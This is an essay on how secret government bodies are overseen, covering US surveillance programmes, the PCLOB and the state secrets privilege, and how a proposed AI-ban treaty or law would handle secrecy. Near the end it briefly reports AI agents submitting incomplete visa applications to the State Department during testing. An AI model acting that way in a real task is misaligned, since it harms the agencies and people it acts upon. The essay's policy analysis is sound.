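Cleared reviewers also lack most of the help that ordinary overseers get from the public. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators examine some of the agency's decisions for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups find out what the agency is doing, complain about it, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

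McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to inspecting agency decisions themselves ("police patrols"). Legislators who patrol spend most of their time on decisions that harmed nobody. People who complain do the searching at their own expense, and they are grateful to the legislator who helps them.

Suppose the chemical inspectorate makes 1,000 decisions a year and treats ten firms unlawfully. If the committee's staff have time to check 50 files at random, they have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten cases. If the ten firms know what happened and can complain, the committee can hear about all of them without opening a file.

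People can raise the alarm about an agency only if they know it has harmed them. Secrecy does the most damage when it keeps them from knowing, and surveillance is the clearest example. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, including their messages to and from Americans. There are nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). As Wyden points out, Americans are not told when officials collect and search their messages, and can't challenge the surveillance in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications. The law relies partly on technology companies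 to object for their users, but Wyden doubts that firms seeking favour with the administration will do so.

Firms usually notice when inspectors arrive to enforce a ban, so they will complain about heavy-handed enforcement even if the inspectors' methods are secret. But nobody will complain about a violator the inspectors missed, since the people it endangers don't know it exists. A review committee that relies on complaints to find problems will therefore hear a lot about the burden of enforcement and almost nothing about missed violations, and it may wrongly conclude that the inspectors are too strict.

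The committee needs to carry out routine inspections to learn about missed violations. But legislators have little electoral reason to spend months in a secure room reading files they can't discuss. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that such weak incentives help explain poor oversight of American intelligence agencies.

### The 54 cases

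The most successful review by people with security clearances in recent decades began after a leak. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over records of its customers' calls. The NSA had been collecting such records in bulk from several companies under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

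Analysts started with a "seed" number they suspected of a link to terrorism and looked up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and sometimes one step further. If every number had 75 new contacts, three steps would reach $75 + 75^2 + 75^3 = 427{,}575$ numbers.

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, defended the telephone records programme by saying that surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases around the world. But that figure also included cases from Section 702, a separate programme. Under questioning that October, he agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. The telephone records had contributed to about a dozen cases.

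Congress and President Obama asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate, according to Common Dreams (2015). The law firm Hunton describes the board as an independent agency within the executive branch, with a chairman and four part-time members. The board received classified briefings and documents, and examined how officials had used the records in particular investigations. It could ask what would have happened in each investigation without the programme. Alexander's total could not show this, because it included any contribution, even if the FBI already had the same information.

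In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (January 2014), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also found "no instance in which the program directly contributed" to discovering an unknown plot (quoted by FreeGovInfo). In one case over seven years the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

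That suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to a Somali militant group. In 2020 a federal appeals court read the classified record of his case and concluded that officials had given the public an exaggerated impression of how much the programme had contributed.

The board's majority also thought the programme was unlawful. As PCLOB explained in a later report, another statute forbids telephone companies to give the government customer records except in listed circumstances, and Section 215 orders are not on the list. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from this finding and from the recommendation to end the programme. They thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, since investigators could also use the records to reassure themselves that a foreign plotter had no American contacts. This is reasonable,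 because a reviewer who counts only dramatic successes will undervalue most police work. But it is a more modest defence than Alexander's, and Congress could weigh it openly because the dissents were public too.

The programme continued for almost two more years. In early 2015 the board listed its main recommendation as "Not implemented". In May an appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The civil liberties groups that sued could show they were affected because the leaked order covered their telephone company. Section 215 was also about to expire, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection that November.

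Under the replacement program, companies kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones with a court's approval. The program cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation, according to the board's 2020 report. The NSA had shut the program down by then, and the legal authority for it lapsed that March.

The board was not solely responsible for this, since the leak, the lawsuit and the deadline also mattered. But neither Snowden's documents nor the appeals court's reading of the statute could settle whether the programme had stopped attacks. That required someone to read the case files and be free to announce the answer.

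### The board after 2025

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. One had only days left in her term. The other two, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. A district judge ruled for them that May, but the appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case.

The dispute is partly about what Congress left out of the law. When Congress created the board in 2004, it put the board in the president's office and said that members served at his pleasure. In 2007 it moved the board out and deleted that phrase, but did not require the president to have a good reason to dismiss a member. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that a lawyer for the two members argued to the appeals court in November 2026 that these changes were meant to keep the board independent. James (2026) warns in *Court Should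 Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies. The members have a difficult case because the same court held in December 2025 that Congress could not protect members of the National Labor Relations Board from dismissal, even with an explicit provision. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) describes that ruling.

The removals left the board with one member and no quorum. Its staff still published a report on Section 702 in April 2026, weeks before Congress was due to vote on renewing the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of renewal, summarises its findings. Almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from the programme. The FBI followed the rules in 98.5 percent of its searches for Americans, and cut the number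 of those searches from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025.

Wyden told colleagues the same month that the FBI's searches for Americans had increased significantly over the past year. Both claims can be right, because officials had reported only about 5,500 searches for 2024. A reader who saw only one of them would get the trend wrong.

A worse problem is that the official compliance rate leaves out searches that nobody logged. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to software filters that let analysts narrow a set of intercepted messages to one American's without the approval and records that the law requires for a search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that auditors can't check searches that were never logged. The board's staff reported that the government now records use of the filters as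 separate searches. But Wyden wrote eleven days after the blog post appeared that the administration had not fixed the problems the court had found.

None of this shows that the staff slanted their findings. But in 2014 five members argued in public and two of them dissented, which gave outsiders some reason to trust that the board hadn't left out inconvenient facts. The 2026 report was the work of staff at a board with only one member left, because the president had dismissed three others the year before. Even if it is accurate, that makes it less useful to the public.

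### The accident report in *Reynolds*

Judges are much harder to dismiss, but they can decline to look at secret evidence. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire while testing secret electronic equipment and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen men aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security. It refused to show the report even to the trial judge in private, and he then ruled for the widows.

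In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that it would reveal military secrets, and that a judge shouldn't always insist on reading the document to find out. The justices thought the widows could learn the cause by questioning the surviving crew, whom the Air Force had offered to make available. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded. The case became the foundation of the state secrets privilege, which the government has since used to resist lawsuits over surveillance and the treatment of prisoners.

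The Air Force later declassified the report, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found a copy through the internet. It described an engine fire and revealed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required. It mentioned the secret equipment but did not explain how it worked.

The families alleged fraud and asked the courts to reopen the case, but lost. The appeals court accepted in 2005 that the Air Force might honestly have been protecting details of the B-29 itself, which was still an important bomber in the early 1950s. So the report does not prove that officials lied, but it does suggest that if the Air Force had let the trial judge read it, he could have given the widows the part about the heat shields and still protected any real secrets.

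### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Defense Department's research agency began work on Total Information Awareness, a set of tools for finding terrorists by searching large collections of records, possibly including purchases, travel and medical treatment. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, headed the program. The public objected strongly, and in September 2003 Congress cut off the money and closed Poindexter's office.

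The same law made an exception for tools used in foreign intelligence against terrorism, and put the details in a classified annex. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that major parts of the project had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters. The central prototype had been renamed "Basketball", and another component had been renamed "Topsail". When Wyden asked at a public hearing that month whether projects had moved to intelligence agencies, the NSA's former director, Michael Hayden, offered to answer in closed session.

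Congress as a body had not been deceived, because its members wrote the exception. Anyone who read the law could learn that some work would continue, so in David Pozen's terms this was a fairly shallow secret. But most of the public thought Congress had ended the project, and outsiders could not find out which tools had survived or whether anybody was using them on Americans.

An agency's abolition is hard to verify when part of the budget is secret. If the legislature let a chemical inspectorate expire, reporters could confirm that its offices were empty, but they could not rule out that an intelligence agency had hired its inspectors and kept its informants.

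### Whether expiry dates force disclosure

Expiry dates ought to help reviewers, because an agency that wants its powers renewed has to persuade legislators, who can demand evidence first. American surveillance law is a good test, because Congress has repeatedly set end dates for its main provisions.

The early renewal deadlines worked poorly. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while the bulk collection of telephone records was still secret. The Justice Department wrote a classified paper about the collection for members of Congress, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House. The government later argued that Congress had approved the programme by renewing the law. The oversight board rejected this argument in 2014, warning that accepting it would undermine the public's ability "to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). In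 2012 Congress also renewed Section 702, while officials refused to acknowledge publicly that they were searching the data collected under it for information about Americans. The 2015 deadline worked much better, but by then Snowden had made the telephone records programme public.

In 2026 reformers tried to use the deadline for renewing Section 702 to get a surveillance court ruling released. The law was due to expire on April 20, but after longer renewals failed in the House, Congress extended it to April 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). By then members knew that the court had ruled on the filters on March 17, but the ruling was classified. Wyden argued that Congress should not vote to renew the law while Americans were "left in the dark", The Intercept (2026) reported.

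Senator Ron Wyden agreed to support extending Section 702 of FISA for another 45 days in exchange for a commitment from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The leaders wrote to the administration that they expected it to release a classified FISA Court opinion within 15 days, "in order to inform the Senate debate". Wyden's office reprints the letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) criticizes the administration for missing that date.

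On June 11 the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension, and the law lapsed the next day. Democrats had turned against renewal because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). The secret ruling was not the main reason the extension failed.

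The administration also missed the September 13 deadline set by federal law to declassify the opinion or publish a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center announced that it had sued for the opinion on November 24 because the intelligence director's office had not answered its request.

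The expiry date had less force than it seemed to because the surveillance continued after it. The March ruling also authorised collection for another year, until March 17, 2027. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that legislators were in no hurry to act. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared that internet companies would start refusing to cooperate.

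The expiry of Section 215 had a similar gap. The law let officials keep using its "business records" powers for investigations that had begun before the expiry. Wyden wrote in April 2026, six years after the powers ended, that the government had more than quadrupled its warrantless collection under them over the past year.

Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that by late November the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met. If they attach the renewal to a defence bill, members may vote on it without seeing the ruling or voting separately on a warrant requirement.

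The 2026 deadline gave reformers leverage. They won a written request and months of press coverage, and reporters learned roughly what the court had objected to. But no official had to publish anything to keep the programme running. An expiry date puts much more pressure on an agency if its work stops on that date, although legislators are then more afraid to let the date pass.

### Thompson and Sagar on accountable secrecy

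Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, pointed out in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about, but that some worthwhile policies fail if everyone knows about them. He thought a democratic government could keep a policy secret only if it had openly justified keeping that kind of policy secret. Citizens need not see the inspectorate's list of targets, but they should be able to argue about whether it may have a secret list, for how long, and who checks it. Thompson also saw value in releasing secrets later, though this can come too late to undo the harm.

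The telephone programme failed Thompson's test, because the public had debated Section 215 without knowing that officials read it as covering nearly everyone's calls. Section 702 does better, because the public can know that the programme exists, that a court criticised it on a particular day, and that the criticism is secret.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that public approval of secrecy in general is enough, because citizens still cannot tell whether officials are abusing it in a particular case. Giving legislators or judges access to the secrets does not solve the problem, since they then work in secret too and the public has to trust them instead. The executive loses control of its secrets if these reviewers can publish whatever they like, but if they can't, voters won't know whether they are diligent.

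Sagar concludes that the most effective check comes from officials who disclose wrongdoing without permission. This troubles him because leakers and newspapers are unelected and choose what to reveal for their own reasons, so he sets demanding conditions. A disclosure should reveal a real abuse of power, rest on strong evidence, avoid disproportionate harm to security, and go no further than necessary. Ideally the source should also come forward so that the public can judge her motives, though he recognises that retaliation often makes this unrealistic.

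The telephone case supports Sagar on how the review began. Cleared legislators and judges had known about the programme for years, but public examination started only after a leak. The case gives less support to his doubts about cleared reviewers, because the board reached a specific conclusion that was unwelcome to the officials who had supplied the evidence, and a court with access to the Moalin file later supported part of it. Snowden also fits Sagar's conditions badly. He gave his name, and there was a strong case for disclosing the telephone programme, but he took a very large number of documents, many of them about foreign operations unrelated to Americans' privacy.

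Officials can also legally report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the intelligence committees. In 2002 several former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste in an NSA data project called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the agency, helped the investigators, who confirmed many of the criticisms in a largely classified report. In 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Drake and others in the group while looking for the source of a different leak. Prosecutors later charged Drake under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept. They dropped the main charges in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to misusing a computer, a misdemeanour.

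## What proposed AI bans would keep secret

No government has yet set up an AI-ban regime, meaning a law or treaty that prohibits developing AI above some level of capability or training scale, together with the bodies that enforce it. Existing proposals give some idea of what such a regime would keep secret, but they leave much for officials to decide later.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has drafted a treaty to stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence, by which its staff mean AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a commentary on each article. They don't expect governments to sign it soon, and they describe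 many of its numbers as guesses. But the draft is specific enough that readers can tell which secrecy it would require and which it would only allow.

### Two governments in charge

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General. The Council can take a positive decision only if all its members agree, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall him. Council members provide the regular budget.

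The draft gives other countries a forum for consultation but no vote on the Council. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two countries lead in AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might accept inspections through a side arrangement without becoming a party, as it does for nuclear material. It could then have even less say over what happens to information about its factories.

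In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Article III doesn't require anyone to publish the change or the reasons for it. Researchers would need to know the new limits to obey them, but the reasons could stay secret.

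| Subject | What the draft requires | What it permits, or the commentary suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries' access (Article III) | A forum where all parties can consult | The Council may invite chosen countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information |
| Large training runs (IV) | Access for the technical body to all code and data, and information for the US and China about declared runs | The technical body may ask for copies of the model |
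| Sensitive data centres (VII) | Continuous checks on how operators use the chips | Less physical access for foreign inspectors |
| Research (VIII) | No publishing or teaching of prohibited research | Countries could enforce this through existing secrecy and export laws |
| Checks on researchers (IX) | Reports to the Council that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible | The technical body might adopt originator control |
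| Intelligence and inspections (X) | The technical body gives the US and China everything it has | Informants may report anonymously |
| Disputes (XI) | Notice to the accused country, the Director-General and the Council | The technical body may hold closed sessions |

### Public limits and private code

The draft states its main limits as public numbers. It measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. It prohibits runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, requires approval for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and does not restrict smaller ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. By Scher and colleagues' optimistic estimate, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the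 upper one. An outside engineer can check that calculation, and argue that the limits are too strict or too loose, without secret information.

Outsiders would learn much less about any particular training run. Before a run in the middle range starts, the developer's government must report it and provide all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the site, and both must approve the run in writing. They may not remove storage devices or data. The technical body must log access and protect the material against copying, but it must also share information about declared runs with the two governments. A company in Paris would therefore have to show its methods to representatives of the two countries where its main competitors are based. Few companies would accept this without strict promises of confidentiality.

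Governments would also have secrets to protect. Article VII requires the technical body to vary its methods according to how sensitive a data centre is for national security. More sensitive sites might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their computers, and that this flexibility would make the agreement easier to sign. They still want proof that nobody uses these sites for forbidden training, but they recognise that countries may not be able to spy on projects inside one another's military facilities, so the sites with lighter physical checks could also be those where other evidence is scarcest.

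### Research that nobody may publish

Limits on computing power stop working if researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, since $3^{4.2}$ is about 100. Developers could then train it without asking for approval, which the draft tries to prevent by restricting research.

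Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It lists better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't make AI more capable in general.

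A division of the technical body "classifies" restricted research as controlled or prohibited, which here means sorting it, not marking it secret. Scientists may do controlled research if their government monitors it and lets the division review it. Governments must prevent prohibited research and must not fund, host, teach or publish it.

A ban on publishing a finding makes it secret in practice, even if the law doesn't call it secret. As a precedent, the commentary cites Restricted Data, the nuclear information that American law treats as secret from the moment it is created, and acknowledges an unresolved constitutional question about applying that rule to private work. It also mentions the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies stop inventors from disclosing or even using their own inventions. A milder precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily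 agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

The comparison with Restricted Data is fair, but Article VIII goes further in one respect, because it would prohibit the research itself. The Energy Department reads the Atomic Energy Act as allowing a physicist to work out a bomb design and keep it private. Article VIII's subject is narrower than "all data concerning" nuclear weapons, since it covers only work that would bring superintelligence closer or weaken verification. That limit would make the rule harder to apply, because an official can usually tell whether a paper is about uranium enrichment but may have to guess whether a new training method will matter in five years.

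Researchers would need to know what the ban covers, but violators could use a precise list of prohibited methods to learn which ones are promising. A vague list would frighten people away from lawful work, as the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon said the atomic rules did in 1957. For training runs above the lower limit, the draft partly avoids the problem with a whitelist of approved techniques. If the technical body published the whitelist, readers would learn which methods it considered safe, but not whether a method missing from the list was dangerous or just hadn't been reviewed yet.

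Some people would make prohibited discoveries by accident. Article IX of the draft agreement requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain these discoveries, and to share the reports with the division that controls research. Every country in the agreement has a representative in that division, but the draft doesn't specify whether all the representatives would read every report. If they did, a discovery too dangerous to publish could reach dozens of governments, some of which might want to use it.

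### What the governments would tell each other

The technical body could check for forbidden research by arranging for American and Chinese officials to interview scientists, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The technical body must report its findings confidentially to the Executive Council.

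In their commentary on Article IX, Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might borrow practices from intelligence agencies. One is originator control, also called the third-party rule, which they note can shut out "potentially even oversight bodies". The text of Article IX does not contain this rule, and negotiators could adopt or reject it without changing the article.

Originator control would also conflict with Article X, which requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" anything from them. If France gave the technical body intelligence about a hidden data centre on condition that nobody else saw it, the body would have to break either its promise to France or the treaty. France would probably foresee this and tell only an ally it trusted, or nobody. Article IV would oblige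 France to report an illegal training run it discovered, but Article X would not require it to hand over the underlying intelligence.

The same clause could endanger informants. Article X requires the technical body to protect their identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. It also voids any employment contract that would stop them from reporting violations, and it requires governments to offer them asylum. But if a Chinese engineer reports a secret training run in China, the clause requires the technical body to pass her report to the Chinese government. Anonymous reporting would help, though the details of a report often show who wrote it. A final treaty would need an explicit exception for informants.

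These protections apply to people who tell the coalition or one of its governments about violations of the agreement, or about other activities that seriously risk human extinction. They do not obviously cover an inspector who tells a newspaper that the technical body is exaggerating its success.

A country that suspects another of breaking the agreement can request a challenge inspection. The inspected country must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. The Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, go ahead unless three-quarters of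 its council vote against them.

The draft relies instead on the intelligence agencies of the United States and China. Each country would run its own verification effort, and all parties would promise not to hide their activities from one another's satellites and other remote sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar openness in the 1991 START treaty, when they agreed to give each other almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Article X would make AI projects much less secret between Washington and Beijing, but it would not require either government to inform the public.

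American law would make it easy to keep such information from the public. The president's order on classification presumes that information supplied in confidence by a foreign government, or by an international body of governments, would damage national security if it were disclosed without authorisation. An American agency that received the technical body's confidential reports could therefore classify them with little justification.

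### How long the agreement would last

The remaining articles are a little more open. Article XII provides for public statements when a country uses force against a suspected AI project. Article XIII leaves some disclosure to the Director-General's discretion, so the amount disclosed could vary greatly depending on who holds the office. Article XIV schedules a review conference every three years.

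Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. In discussing the proposal, they write that the conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, and controls against misuse. The details are open to debate. If a review conference could not agree on anything, the ban would continue.

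### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent U.S. ban on superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives September 3, 2026, as the date they introduced it, but a press release from Sanders's Senate office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also noted that the full text was not yet out.

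The sponsors announced the bill on September 3 and almost certainly introduced it on September 23. In a later release, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they said they had introduced it "today". ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* dates their statement to a Wednesday. September 23 was a Wednesday, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both covered the bill that day.

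The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban, monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law could face forced dissolution (a "corporate death penalty"), and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Unlike the ban, the pause would be temporary, but its length would depend partly on how quickly the department finished this work.

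In their press release announcing the bill, Sanders and Casar do not mention classification, requests for information, reports to Congress or an expiry date. A press release could easily leave these out, so their absence is no evidence that the bill omits them. The sponsors promise that leading scientists will advise the department, and MeriTalk describes an advisory board of AI experts. The board's usefulness would depend heavily on whether its members could see classified test results and could publish their disagreements, as two members of the privacy board did in 2014.

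If the bill contained no secrecy rules, the ordinary rules on classification and freedom of information would apply. Officials could often classify what the department learned about the vulnerabilities of computer systems, but not a private laboratory's own research. The exemptions for law-enforcement techniques and companies' trade secrets would let the department withhold many of its other records. A rule making AI research secret from the moment it is created would need a clear act of Congress.

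If the tests for superintelligence were secret, companies and the public also might not know exactly what the bill had banned. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release sets a considerably higher threshold, describing AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. MIRI's limit on training can be checked by counting operations, but finding out whether a system matches a human requires testing it.

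The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It lapses unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### AI tests that are already classified

President Trump's June 2026 order for classified cyber tests already makes some AI evaluation secret. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Federal agencies had until August 1 to set up the tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

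The order's provisions for companies are all voluntary. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, under rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. The order does not require the agencies to report the results to Congress or publish anything, and the testing has no end date. The Commerce Department already ran a separate voluntary programme for testing models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

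There are good reasons to classify part of this. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and if it published the scores, hackers could see which model to use. The case for a secret threshold is weaker. A company that guesses wrong about the threshold loses little under a voluntary order, but under a criminal ban its staff could go to prison for exceeding a limit they were not allowed to know. American courts expect criminal laws to give fair warning, so a ban with a completely secret threshold would be open to challenge.

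The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a broader testing programme in the Energy Department within 90 days. A summary on Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker, describes "standardized and classified testing" of advanced AI, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. Outside experts would make independent assessments "to the extent feasible", which allows the department to do without them. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

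Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers would receive formal reports on the risks the tests revealed, and the programme would help Congress assess the danger of superintelligence. At least some results would therefore leave the department despite the secrecy. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal includes a programme of the same name in the same department, according to her office. It would also collect data on how likely AI incidents are, including cases where people lose control of a system. Under either version, the department that has kept nuclear secrets for half a century would also test AI.

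In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the branch of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear stockpile, began testing models from the AI company Anthropic in a classified setting to see whether they would reveal dangerous weapons information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology, and that the filter had been 96 percent accurate in early tests. Outsiders can't fully check a result like this, because a realistic question about bomb design, or its correct answer, may be Restricted Data. Anthropic has the same difficulty to some extent and must rely on the agency to tell it which answers are dangerous.

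### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The name is misleading because his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Force coordinates policy and has no ban to enforce. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and others.

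The White House has released little detail about the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter, known only from media reports, under which the Force examines risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and water supplies. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and two outside participants are David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that after the first meeting, Clayton described committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A council of presidential science advisers led by Sacks will also study the risks of AI with outside experts, including Nobel laureates.

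The Force's choices on incident reporting may matter more for secrecy than the appointment of an intelligence chief, which doesn't show that the Force will classify its work. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton calls incident reporting a central priority, and the Force is considering whether to make it compulsory. In one case he cited, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. A reporting law could give officials the best record anywhere of how often AI systems misbehave, but Congress would have to decide separately whether anyone else could read it.

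The Force has 120 days to report to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which gives it until about the beginning of February 2027. The report is due to cover civil liberties and the harm that excessive regulation might do, as well as the dangers of AI.

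## Whether an AI-ban agency could be reviewed from outside

Congress has not given any federal agency the power to stop AI development, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes, so anyone who wants to know whether outsiders could review an AI-ban agency has to test a design on paper. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough for that. A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. To decide whether to close the agency, reviewers need evidence on whether the danger persists and whether enforcement reduces it.
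2. The agency would hold most of that evidence as secrets.
3. The people allowed to see the evidence would depend on the agency or share its outlook.
4. A ban on research would also shrink the independent expertise that outsiders need to make a rival estimate.
5. Outsiders therefore could not build a sound case for closure, and the agency would continue by default.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole, though critics of an AI pause have made parts of it. Matthew Barnett warns in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that governments could extend a pause they had meant to be temporary. His example is Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which was supposed to last three months and became part of a plan to close every plant. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists the same risk among the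 arguments against a moratorium on computer systems that have minds.

Germany is an imperfect parallel because it had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had only postponed the closures in 2010. Most of the evidence on reactor safety was also public, so the case suggests that a temporary stop can become permanent without secrecy.

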